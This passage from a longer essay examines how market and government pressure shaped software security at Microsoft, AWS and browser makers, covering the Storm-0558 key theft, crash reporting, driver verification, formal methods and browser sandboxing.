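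Fixing the weakness would not have stopped the SolarWinds campaign. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the attackers had used Golden SAML in 15% (about nine) of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by early 2021. He also insisted that they had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product, which is true only if the ability to forge AD FS tokens doesn't count as a vulnerability.

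Unlike most security fixes, the one Harris proposed would have been visible to customers, who would have had to sign in a second time every morning. Microsoft expected them to dislike this enough to hurt sales, but it never found out whether they would. The New York Police Department is the only customer known to have had the choice. Harris explained the weakness to a senior technology official there, who agreed to turn the feature off. A single case is thin evidence, but it suggests that some buyers would have accepted the second sign-in if they had understood the danger.

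### How a stolen key opened officials' email

In May and June 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, reconstructed the theft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

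The attackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal email. The danger was much the same as with Golden SAML, but because the key was Microsoft's, it put far more people at risk than one employer's key would.

A key that old should no longer have worked, as Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Regular replacement would have made a stolen copy useless. But Microsoft still replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm to tell staff that a key was getting old.

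Even then, a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where their programs could look up the keys for both consumer and business accounts. It did not adequately update the code that distinguished the two kinds of key, so its business email service, Exchange Online, accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. This let the attackers open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

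Two of these mistakes therefore began with customers wanting a service that stayed up and a simpler way to look up keys. Pausing key replacement served the first demand by removing one cause of outages. Microsoft could have met both demands safely by automating key replacement, as it had intended, and separating the keys properly. But customers, who would have noticed an outage within minutes, had no way to tell that a key was seven years old.

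The State Department discovered the theft through a rule its security staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of mailbox access for unusual activity. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated its alert in mid-June 2023 and called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into someone's device, and took ten days to realise that they were making their own tokens with a Microsoft key.

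### Logs as a paid extra

The State Department could run its rule only because it had bought G5, one of Microsoft's more expensive government licences. Cheaper licences did not include the MailItemsAccessed log. Victims in Britain lacked it, so the country's National Cyber Security Centre found it harder to check what Microsoft told it about the attackers' earlier activity.

The State Department's purchase of the log protected many people who had not paid for it. After the department called Microsoft, the company identified 21 other affected organisations and 503 individual accounts. Customers deciding whether to buy the log had little reason to consider the benefit to others, so too few were likely to buy and monitor it.

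Charging for security features also lets a vendor earn money from worries about its own products. After SolarWinds, Microsoft developed an efficient way to detect the effects of forged sign-ins but, according to ProPublica, offered it only through Sentinel, a paid add-on. When a senator asked what Microsoft had done about Golden SAML before the attack, Smith listed steps customers could have taken, including buying two other Microsoft products.

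The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted every cloud provider to record all access to customers' business data, keep the records for at least six months and let customers see them at no extra charge. A customer that cannot see who has opened its mailboxes cannot protect itself or judge whether its provider is doing a good job. There is still a case for charging something, since storing and searching logs costs money, and the board accepted that many customers would need extra tools to analyse them.

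Microsoft had begun to change its prices by then. In July 2023, soon after it disclosed the theft, it announced that it would give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge, following talks with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These logs had been just as useful to customers before the theft, but now a government agency was asking for the change and the public knew how the State Department had caught the attackers.

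### What the review board found

The board concluded that the theft "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Its strongest evidence came from interviews with Microsoft's competitors, all of which had protections that Microsoft lacked.

Google recorded as many of its tokens as it could in a database when it issued them, so that it could reject a token it had never issued. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys and signed each request so that the signature authorised only that action. Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys. Any of these designs would have helped prevent, limit or reveal the theft.

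These companies sold cloud services to much the same customers as Microsoft, so customer demand alone cannot explain why they were better protected. The board traced their precautions to a series of break-ins in 2009, when hackers linked to Storm-0558 attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google rebuilt its sign-in system after losing some of its own secrets. Few buyers could have known that Google's tokens were safer than Microsoft's, since the board had to question each company to find out. The board recommended that CISA check every year which protections the main providers use and publish the results, which would let buyers compare providers.

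The board also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company said that the attackers had probably used an engineer's account to get the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved for engineers to examine, after a system failure in 2021 had left it there. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public account until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed the explanation would also have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. By the end of the review, Microsoft had considered 46 theories and still didn't know how the attackers got the key.

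While the board was working, Microsoft disclosed another break-in. Russian government hackers had read corporate email at Microsoft, and the company later said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It suggested that managers consider putting new cloud features aside until security had improved substantially.

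### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, nearly three months after the US government ordered the review. The programme applies to how the company designs, builds, tests and runs all its products. After the board reported, Nadella told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security".

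By April 2025 the initiative had 28 main objectives and had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). That is 374,000 engineer-months, about 22 times the roughly 17,000 used in the 2002 stand-down, when 8,500 engineers worked for about two months. The ratio somewhat overstates the increase in Microsoft's commitment, because the company is much bigger now and may be counting security work it would have done anyway.

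Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because the company had not paused development of its main products the way it did in 2002. The objection is fair, since outsiders can see when a product is late but cannot check how Microsoft counted its 34,000 engineers. Thurrott nevertheless thought the company seemed sincere about doing better.

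Microsoft also changed what it rewards. In May 2024 it said that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reported that every employee now has a security priority tied to performance reviews. This directly addresses Warfield's complaint about promotions. How well it works will depend on who judges progress, because executives could meet a target for closing old accounts while attackers got in another way.

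The initiative's progress reports mostly measure how much protective work Microsoft has done. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gave these figures, among others:

- Sign-in methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) covered 99.97% of the combinations of user and device at Microsoft.
- The company had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources on its network.
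- It had shut down 1.4 million unused apps.
- It had repaired more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software.

Much of this work is valuable because attackers often enter through a forgotten app or a stolen password, and each one that Microsoft removes leaves them fewer ways in. But the figures do not show whether break-ins have become rarer or less harmful. Customers would learn more from figures on how long intruders go unnoticed and how often Microsoft finds them before a customer does. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and a customer discovered the intrusion.

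A separate summary, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having met their target, three as close to it and twelve as having made significant progress. If the initiative still has 28 objectives, the other ten had not made what Microsoft considered significant progress.

### Break-ins since the overhaul

In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, on their own servers. Patches that Microsoft had released earlier that month did not fully close the holes, and it had to issue emergency updates. Some attackers also stole keys that would let them return after a customer had installed the new patches, so customers had to replace their keys too. This was a poor result for a company in the second year of a security overhaul, although it involved an older kind of product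 than the cloud services at the centre of the board's review.

In August 2026 Microsoft announced that it had fixed a flaw in Entra ID, the cloud service that checks sign-ins for its business customers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, could have let an outsider run programs inside the service without signing in. Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, reported that attackers had used it, but Microsoft later contradicted this. The next month Microsoft patched another flaw with a score of 10, in its Azure AI Foundry service. *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported no sign that anyone had exploited that flaw.

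The Entra ID announcement can be read as progress. One of Microsoft's own engineers found the flaw, and customers had nothing to install. The Cyber Safety Review Board had complained that cloud providers often keep quiet about flaws when customers don't need to act. Microsoft said it published this one for transparency. A company that becomes more open will announce more flaws, so an increase in announcements does not prove that its software is getting worse.

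The breach that Microsoft confirmed in November 2026 is harder to excuse. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Microsoft introduced a flaw into a service for monitoring sign-in systems on 23 July, less than two weeks after publishing its progress report. Microsoft discovered the flaw 109 days later and repaired it ten days after that. Meanwhile, attackers read administrators' email addresses and some details of customers' accounts. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) warned that this information could help the attackers with phishing.

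The harm was small compared with 2023. The flaw exposed no passwords or working keys, and Microsoft found no unauthorised changes. The service did give out an expired certificate, which it had used to connect to a system Microsoft shut down in late 2024. The certificate was harmless, but the initiative had been removing leftovers of this kind by the million.

### Whether customers left

Most customers seem to have stayed. After SolarWinds, Microsoft won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Google and Oracle. It disclosed the Storm-0558 theft days into the financial year that ended in June 2024, and the board's report came out later that year. Its cloud revenue grew by 23% over the same financial year, to about $137 billion. ProPublica noted that Microsoft's shares had risen 106% since the SolarWinds attack became public.

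None of these figures measures how many customers left. Investors were excited about AI, and rapid growth can hide some departures. Azure might have grown even faster with a better security record. But if customers had left in large numbers, the loss would probably be visible in the revenue. In 2003, a shortfall of a few hundred million dollars in contracts was enough to make Microsoft's managers discuss security with investors.

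Bundling helps explain why customers stayed. Suppose a company pays Microsoft $50 a month per employee for email, documents, sign-in and security tools together, and a rival offers a safer sign-in service for $5. If Microsoft takes only $1 off the bundle for customers who don't need its sign-in service, switching adds $4 per employee to the monthly bill. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is $480,000 a year, in addition to the work of connecting its programs to the new service.

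Nearly every program employees use depends on the sign-in system, so reconnecting those programs may be the bigger obstacle. That dependence also makes the sign-in system one of the most valuable products to sell first. According to Harris, customers who bought Microsoft's sign-in products often went on to buy its other cloud services. Nick DiCola, one of Harris's former managers, said winning new markets was urgent because customers "tend to buy that product forever".

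A partial move away from Microsoft would not always have made customers safer, either. The AD FS weakness exposed everyone who used the program, including those who kept their data in Amazon's cloud instead of Azure.

### Which changes customers asked for

Customers asked Microsoft for security, and it was one of their main reasons for moving to the cloud, where specialists would install the patches that their own overworked staff had neglected. But customers could mostly judge the service only by its ease of use and uptime. Microsoft delivered both, sometimes by weakening security.

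Government pressure accounts for more of the repairs after 2023. Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key because the review board kept asking, and CISA helped bring about the free logs. It is less clear what prompted the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft announced before the board reported, when it faced both angry customers and an official investigation. The stronger commitments, including the link to executives' pay, came after the report.

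The board could not fine Microsoft or order it to do anything, so its influence came from publicity and the possibility that Congress or government buyers would act on its findings. The State Department had acted as a demanding customer when it paid for better logs, studied them and complained. The Pentagon, by contrast, was seeking to expand its use of Microsoft products in June 2024, two months after the board published its findings.

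## Crash reports, outages and mathematical verification of software

Most victims of the hackers who stole Microsoft's key saw no sign that anything was wrong, but users could not miss a Windows crash. The screen turned blue, unsaved work vanished, and the user usually blamed Microsoft. The company responded by building a system that counted crashes around the world, and then turned basic research into a tool that could prove a program obeyed certain rules. Amazon later used related methods to avoid losing its cloud customers' data.

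### Counting crashes

By the late 1990s Windows and Office ran on tens of millions of computers, and programmers could no longer read error reports one at a time. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, the system Microsoft built to process the reports automatically. It started running in 1999 and covered about a billion computers ten years later.

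When a program crashes, Windows makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the failing instruction. If the user agrees, Windows sends the label to Microsoft, which groups reports with the same label into a "bucket" because they probably have the same cause. More than 90% of reports end there, because Microsoft already has enough information about that bucket. For the rest, the computer also sends a small extract of its memory, and Microsoft's servers apply about 500 rules of thumb to work out which code was at fault. Users get a link to a fix if there is one. In 2009, 47% of reports about crashes in the core of Windows led to a software update.

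Up to 37% of reports from a test version of PowerPoint may have been sorted into the wrong bucket. But rough sorting was good enough because a few bugs caused so many of the crashes. In the same round of Office tests, the largest buckets, which made up well under 1% of all buckets, held a quarter of all reports.

Programmers could therefore start with the bugs that affected the most people, "not just the bugs hit by the loudest customers". A crash at a dentist's office with three computers now counted as much as a crash at the Air Force, even though the dentist could never have got a meeting with Steve Ballmer. Programmers were also four to five times more likely to fix a bug reported by the system than one reported by a person, because automatic reports recorded what was happening inside the computer. Every Microsoft product team required a significant fall in crash reports before releasing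 its software.

### Other companies' drivers

Most of the crashes that brought down a whole computer began in software that Microsoft hadn't written. Microsoft's *Crash Dump Analysis*, a blog post by an employee, broke down the causes of the crashes that users had reported by April 2004:

| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Other companies' device drivers | 70% |
| Unknown, because the crash had damaged too much memory | 15% |
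| Faulty hardware | 10% |
| Microsoft's own code | 5% |

A device driver is a program that lets Windows work with a particular device, such as a printer or graphics card. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one mistake can crash the whole system. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that drivers, including Microsoft's own, caused 85% of Windows XP crashes.

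Microsoft had an interest in these figures, and the blog post concluded that the company was not to blame. But outside researchers cited by Glerum and colleagues also traced more than 75% of system failures to badly written drivers. Drivers accounted for such a large share partly because Microsoft had improved its own code. Simpson (2003), in *Windows XP Embedded with Service Pack 1 Reliability*, noted that core components had still caused a significant number of crashes in Windows 2000.

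Users blamed Windows when a driver failed, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004). Misplaced blame normally weakens the incentive to fix a fault, and it probably did so for the makers of cheap printers. But in this case it fell on Microsoft, which was best able to act because it had designed the interface that all the drivers used and was the only company that could see crash reports from all of them.

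By comparing many of those reports, engineers could find causes that they could not have identified from a single crash. When Microsoft received many crash reports that seemed to point to its own code, it found that 96% of the affected computers were running the same driver from an outside company. Far fewer than 96% of all computers used that driver, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug. Another company began using the crash data in May 2007 and dealt with its 20 most common problems within a month. Its share of all kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8% within five months.

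From 2004 to 2006, most kinds of driver caused fewer crashes each year relative to crashes from faulty hardware. Storage and anti-virus drivers were the exceptions. Glerum and colleagues could not explain the storage result, but they attributed the anti-virus result to constant pressure to add features and rewrite the software, which meant that customers who wanted protection against the latest threats were in effect getting less stable computers.

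Crash reports also helped with security, because attacks often crash the program they target. A team at Microsoft used the reports to identify attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. But attacks that don't cause a crash, such as later ones that used forged sign-in tokens, don't produce a report.

### How SLAM checks a driver

A crash report arrives only after a customer's computer has crashed. In early 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research started a project called SLAM to find driver bugs by analysing the code instead. Driver quality had already worried the company for years when SLAM began, two years before the security push of 2002.

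Windows drivers must follow many rules about how they use the kernel. One concerns locks, which stop two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. A driver must alternate between taking a lock and releasing it. If it tries to take a lock it already holds, it waits forever for itself to release the lock, and the computer may freeze.

Suppose a printer driver sends a page while holding the lock on the queue of print jobs. If sending fails, it releases the lock to let other programs use the queue, then takes it again to mark the job as failed:

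```
1  take the lock
2  send the page
3  if sending failed, release the lock
4  if sending failed, take the lock and mark the job
5  release the lock
```

SLAM begins with a simplified copy of the program that tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. The copy has no record of whether sending failed, so it can either carry out or skip each of lines 3 and 4. SLAM searches every path through the copy and finds one that skips line 3 but carries out line 4, taking the lock twice.

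SLAM then tests whether the real program could follow the same path. The alarm is false, because sending would have to succeed at line 3 and fail at line 4, and nothing in between changes the result. SLAM therefore adds a second fact to the copy, whether sending failed, and searches again. The search is quick because two true-or-false facts allow only four combinations at each line. This time every path obeys the rule.

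The simplified copy can do everything the real program can, and some things the real program can't. So if no path through the copy breaks the rule, that proves no path through the real program does either.

Suppose a programmer inserts a line between 3 and 4 that records the page as failed if the paper has jammed. The page can then succeed at line 3 and count as failed at line 4. The program can now take the lock twice, and SLAM shows the programmer the steps that lead to this. An ordinary test would catch this bug only if the paper happened to jam at the right moment.

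The cycle of simplifying, searching, testing and refining can in principle go on forever, but SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time on large classes of drivers, according to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*. It could not handle programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, or faults that arise when several parts of a program run at the same time. Drivers suited it well because they were fairly small and thousands of them had to obey the same rules.

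### The Static Driver Verifier

Bob Rinne, a manager in the Windows division, tested the idea by giving the researchers a real bug to look for in a floppy-disk driver. SLAM found it in March 2001. Rinne's organisation later formed a team to work on driver quality and hired two verification specialists to help turn SLAM into a product, the Static Driver Verifier. Many people in the division remained unsure whether the project had succeeded until a Windows vice-president approved it in April 2003. That November, outside developers tried the tool on their own drivers at a conference. Almost all of them found at least one bug, and they pleaded for a public release.

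Ball and colleagues concluded that a product group will adopt a solution to a pressing problem far more readily than a new technology. They doubted they could ever have persuaded Windows managers to adopt SLAM as a general tool for analysing code. Customers had demanded fewer crashes, and the researchers found a way to use their mathematics to meet that demand.

By early 2004, six people in the Windows division were working on the verifier full time. At the rate of pay implied by the 2002 stand-down, they cost less than $1 million a year. Researchers, interns and computers added to that, but the total was still a small fraction of the $100 million Microsoft spent on the stand-down.

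While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran the verifier on 140 drivers after using all its other tools, and still found 270 real bugs. Between 90% and 98% of the faults the verifier reported were genuine, depending on the type of driver. Microsoft fixed all the bugs the verifier found in its own drivers and corrected the sample drivers it gave to other companies, whose programmers often copied them.

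The verifier's effect on other companies' drivers is unclear. Those drivers caused most of the crashes, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives no figures for them because Microsoft had no reliable data. Many of these companies were also using crash reports to fix bugs, so a fall in crashes would not show which tool had caused it.

Writing the rules was a large part of the work. Some early ideas for them came from a Windows engineer's document called "Common Driver Reliability Problems". Early on, a senior manager remarked that writing a rule required a PhD. By 2009 the verifier had more than 210 rules, and engineers and interns with no background in verification had written or revised about 150 of them.

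In Windows 8.1, a newer engine called Corral replaced SLAM inside the Static Driver Verifier, as *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (2014) explains. Microsoft no longer supports the verifier, and CodeQL, which searches code as if it were a database, will be the main tool for checking drivers, according to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*. CodeQL doesn't attempt the same exhaustive search of a driver's possible behaviour. But companies must use it if they want Microsoft to certify their hardware, according to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier*, so it may reach careless companies that would never have chosen to use it.

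### Rare timing faults at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. It keeps several copies of customers' data on different machines, so that one broken machine doesn't destroy the data. Keeping the copies identical is difficult. For example, a shop might store its orders on machines A and B. If B fails, A might accept a new order and then fail just as B comes back. If B then takes over with its outdated copy, the order is lost.

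Testing is bad at finding such faults because events can happen in so many orders. If two machines each carry out ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. With three machines, there are more than 5 trillion possible orders. A fault that affects one request in a billion would probably never appear in a test of a million requests. But Amazon's S3 storage service was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013, and at that rate the fault would occur about every 15 minutes.

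*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how its authors, all AWS engineers, wrote formal specifications in TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Formal specifications are mathematical descriptions of what a system must do and how its design is supposed to do it.

A specification for the shop would describe every step the machines can take, including failing and restarting at any moment, and state the property that matters, such as "no confirmed order ever disappears". A program called a model checker then works through every sequence of steps that the design allows. If a sequence loses an order, the program lists the steps that led to the loss. Engineers check a version of the system small enough to search completely, so the result gives high confidence in the design but doesn't prove it correct at every size.

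The first big success was DynamoDB, a database service that AWS launched in January 2012. Tim Rath, who designed how it copies data and recovers from failures, had already simulated lost and delayed messages, run long stress tests and written informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification. The model checker found a bug that could lose customers' data but took at least 35 steps to trigger. Rath was convinced that more reviews and tests of the usual kind would not have found it.

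Other teams had similar results:

| Part of the system | Lines of specification | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of stored data | 645 | One bug, and another in the first attempt to fix it |
| DynamoDB, copying data and tracking machines | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), managing volumes | 102 | Three bugs |
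| Internal lock manager, data structure | 223 | No bugs, though there was one |
| Internal lock manager, copying data | 318 | One bug |

These are enthusiasts' accounts of their own projects, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The closest case involved a bug that several reviews had missed and that was found only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu, an engineer new to TLA+, took two weeks to learn it and describe the algorithm. The model checker then found the bug in seconds and showed that the fix his colleagues had reviewed didn't work.

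No customer seems to have asked for this work. Chris Newcombe began looking for better methods because he was unhappy with the quality of systems that the company considered successful. But AWS had promised to keep customers' data safe, and a customer that lost its order records would notice and know that AWS was to blame. Apologies and service credits, which are discounts on later bills, could not restore lost data, so prevention was worth more here than in most software.

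AWS also had a reason to pay for specifications that was largely unrelated to customers' complaints. Engineers were willing to make risky design changes to speed up their systems when they could check those changes. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that a specification helped cut the messages needed to complete a transaction in the Aurora database from two round trips to one and a half. A separate proof let AWS speed up an encryption routine by as much as 94%. Such speed gains help explain why managers set aside time for the work, and they make it hard to say how much of it customer demand alone would have supported.

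### Beyond the design

When engineers first hear about TLA+, they usually ask how anyone knows that the finished program matches the specification. Newcombe and colleagues answered that they did not know. AWS has since narrowed this gap with PObserve, a tool it built in 2023 to compare the logs of running systems with their specifications. These specifications are written in P, because many engineers had struggled with the mathematics of TLA+ and P is closer to ordinary programming. AWS used P to check the design when it changed S3 so that customers would always see the latest version of their data.

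For some security boundaries, AWS now goes further and proves properties of the code itself. Firecracker isolates customers who share a physical machine, and AWS has proved key properties of the part that handles their access to virtual devices. AWS also published the proofs and tests for Cedar, its language for writing access permissions, so that users could check them. This is a rare remedy for information asymmetry, although only customers with unusual expertise can use it.

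Firecracker and Cedar show that a vendor may pay to prevent a failure that its customers have not yet suffered. Such a failure would still harm customers, who would have good reason to leave if strangers could read their data.

Some outages involve no mistake in the logic. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and slows down for a moment. Its customers' programs time out and resend their requests, so it now receives 3,000 a second. It falls further behind, which causes more retries, and it may stay overwhelmed long after the original problem has gone. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of downtime in cloud systems. AWS increasingly uses simulations to study them, but the tools are still at an early stage.

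A proof also covers only the properties and the parts of a system that someone chose to describe. Engineers had checked only that Amazon's lock manager would never do anything wrong, so they missed a bug that could have stopped it from making progress. A correct design for copying DynamoDB's data could not have prevented the outage of October 2025, which began in the separate system that managed the database's internet addresses. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help engineers write specifications, which should make it easier to cover more parts, but someone will still have to decide which properties are worth checking.

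Microsoft based that decision largely on customers' crashes. The verifier's rules covered how a driver should interact with Windows, because breaking them could crash the computer. A webcam driver could follow all of them while secretly sending a stranger video of everyone who visited the house. Windows would keep running, so Microsoft would receive no crash report, and the visitors might never have bought anything from Microsoft or the webcam's maker.

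## Browser competition and browser security

Windows users could replace Microsoft's web browser, Internet Explorer, in a few minutes for free, whereas they could do little about another company's faulty driver. In the early 2000s hardly anyone switched, and Microsoft almost stopped developing the browser. It started again when a serious rival appeared. We can therefore compare Microsoft's work on the browser with and without competition, but competition may not explain all of the difference, because the company's wider security programme began during the same years.

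### Internet Explorer without a rival

Microsoft beat Netscape, the leading browser of the mid-1990s, partly by giving Internet Explorer away with Windows. Slivka (2021), who led the first Internet Explorer team, recalled in *6/15/2022* that the browser's market share peaked at 95% in 2004. *The rise of Chrome* (Tamary and Feitelson, 2015) reports that Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006.

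In May 2003 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 6 would be the last version released separately from Windows. Neowin's *Internet Explorer 7 Beta 1* reported that later improvements would come with new versions of Windows. Anyone who wanted a better Microsoft browser would have had to wait for the next Windows, and probably pay for it.

Accounts of this neglect differ. Willison (2004) quoted an unnamed Microsoft executive as saying that the company had "effectively disbanded the Internet Explorer group after killing Netscape". Thurrott's *Arc Browser is a Revelation on the Mac* disputes the idea that Microsoft simply saw no need to innovate. In his account, the company had moved the team to Longhorn, the next version of Windows, to build web features into the operating system, and the project then ran years late. Both accounts could be true. A company with a strong rival would have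 been much less likely to move its browser team to another project and leave it there.

In June 2004 attackers planted code on websites that ran Microsoft's IIS and used it to infect visitors who came with Internet Explorer. The US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team then updated its advice to say that people could reduce their exposure by using a different browser. A report carried by Information Security News overstated this as telling people to stop using Internet Explorer. According to the advisory, which Mozilla quotes, Microsoft had built parts of the browser so deeply into Windows that a flaw in them often gave attackers significant access to the whole system. Other programs used the same parts, so switching browsers reduced the danger but did not remove it.

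Firefox 1.0 came out that November. Volunteers and staff at Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape, had built it as a free browser whose code anyone could read. It also had tabs, which let people keep several pages open in one window. According to BetaNews' *Microsoft Exec Talks IE7, RSS*, Internet Explorer's product manager, Gary Schare, was still explaining in late 2004 why Microsoft had no plans to add tabs.

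Microsoft changed its mind within months, and on 15 February 2005 Bill Gates announced a new version of Internet Explorer for existing Windows XP users. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Changes Course* (2005) called this "a complete about-face" and said the aim was to stop customers leaving over security and missing features. Gates promised "a new level of security", with protection against phishing and malicious software, according to Datamation's *What do James Bond, the Roman Empire and Netscape have in common?*. The unnamed executive said Microsoft also wanted a better browser to help it compete with Google in search.

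Microsoft released Internet Explorer 7 in October 2006, six days before Firefox 2.0. By about then, Internet Explorer's share had fallen from 96% in 2002 to 85%, according to Creative Bloq's *Dean Hachamovitch*. Microsoft therefore still had at least five out of six users when it restarted work on the browser. A fairly small loss was enough to make it reverse its 2003 decision, though users waited 20 months for the new version.

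Competition doesn't explain every improvement. The worms had already led Microsoft to make Internet Explorer safer in Service Pack 2, three months before Firefox 1.0 appeared.

### What safer browsers cost

Google launched its Chrome browser in September 2008 and advertised it as fast, simple and secure. It charged nothing for Chrome and earned money when people used it to search. According to Jo, Apple received about $1 billion from Google in 2014 for searches made through Safari, and Mozilla got more than 90% of its income, roughly $100 million, from similar deals. A browser maker can therefore lose a lot of money when users leave, even though they pay nothing for the browser.

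Chrome's main protection was its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a compromised program can do. Suppose someone opens a recipe page that contains a malicious photo. The part of the browser that draws the page runs in the sandbox as a separate process, a running program with its own memory. If an attacker uses the photo to take over that process, they still cannot open the user's files, such as a tax return. To do that, they need a second vulnerability, either in the more trusted process that handles file requests or in Windows.

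Sandboxing uses extra memory and processing time, and engineers must decide what each process may do. Google still considers this a serious burden. It would like to write more of Chrome in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, partly because Rust code could safely do complex work without a sandbox slowing it down.

Chrome also installed updates silently in the background. Microsoft's customers had often left patches unused for months, so this removed one of the main weaknesses of selling software first and fixing it later. The risk is that a bad update reaches everyone quickly, but companies that want to vet each change can choose a slower release schedule. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that engineers can assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the repair, in one or two days, but that the repair doesn't protect users until they restart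 the browser. People with many tabs open have good reason to put that off. Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

Browser makers also competed for the researchers who find vulnerabilities. Mozilla had been paying bug bounties, rewards for reporting flaws privately, since 2004. Google began paying them for Chrome in January 2010. That July Mozilla raised its top reward from $500 to $3,000, and within a week Google raised its own to $3,133.70. Microsoft first paid for flaws in Internet Explorer in 2013, during a one-month trial. Bounties cost little for companies of this size, since a hundred rewards of $3,000 would total $300,000, about the annual cost of a couple of experienced engineers.

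Site Isolation was a more demanding step, at least for users' computers. Chrome's original sandbox protected the computer from a malicious page, but pages from different websites could share a process. An attacker who took over that process might read data from a bank's page in the same memory. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in processors that could let a page read memory in its own process without first taking over the process. Google responded that year by turning on Site Isolation, which put each website in its own process, for nearly all desktop users.

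Google estimated that Site Isolation raised Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%. For a browser using 4 gigabytes, that is around half a gigabyte, and people already mocked Chrome for using too much memory. Users could see the increase in a list of running programs but could not see the security benefit. Mozilla didn't bring a comparable design to most Firefox users until late 2021, so Google seems to have accepted a competitive disadvantage for about three years. Customer demand is a poor explanation for that. Google had other reasons to improve browser security, since its users kept their email and documents on its websites, and the hackers who broke into the company in 2009 had used a flaw in Internet Explorer.

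### A comparison that Google paid for

In late 2011 the security consultancy Accuvant compared Chrome, Internet Explorer and Firefox on Windows 7 by assessing how much each browser's built-in protections would hinder an attacker who had found a flaw. Earlier comparisons had often counted the flaws each company fixed, which is a rough measure of security. The Register (2011) reported that Accuvant ranked Chrome first, Internet Explorer a close second and Firefox third.

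The biggest difference was in sandboxing, where Chrome's restrictions were the tightest. Internet Explorer let a compromised page process read most things on the computer but blocked a few kinds of change. Firefox let it do anything an ordinary user could, according to eSecurity Planet's *Which Browser is Best for Security?*. Internet Explorer did better at protecting the component that turns a web page's code into fast machine code, using every technique the researchers thought necessary, while Firefox used none.

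Google's funding of the study caused some controversy (Dark Reading's *Chrome Shines Bright in Controversial Security Fight*). A sponsor can influence a result without touching the data by choosing a test that suits its product, and a test of sandboxing suited Chrome. An earlier NSS Labs survey had favoured Internet Explorer because it tested how well browsers blocked downloads that trick people into installing malware (Tom's Hardware's *Google-funded Study Found Chrome to be Safest Browser*). A buyer could reasonably have cared about either kind of protection.

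Accuvant's ranking has some independent support. Tamary and Feitelson ran a public set of security tests on every version of the three browsers from mid-2008 to the end of 2013, and nearly always found the same order. Their tests covered different protections from Accuvant's, mostly those that stop one website from interfering with another. Whatever the exact gap, Internet Explorer had moved in seven years from being the browser that a government agency advised people to avoid to a respectable second place.

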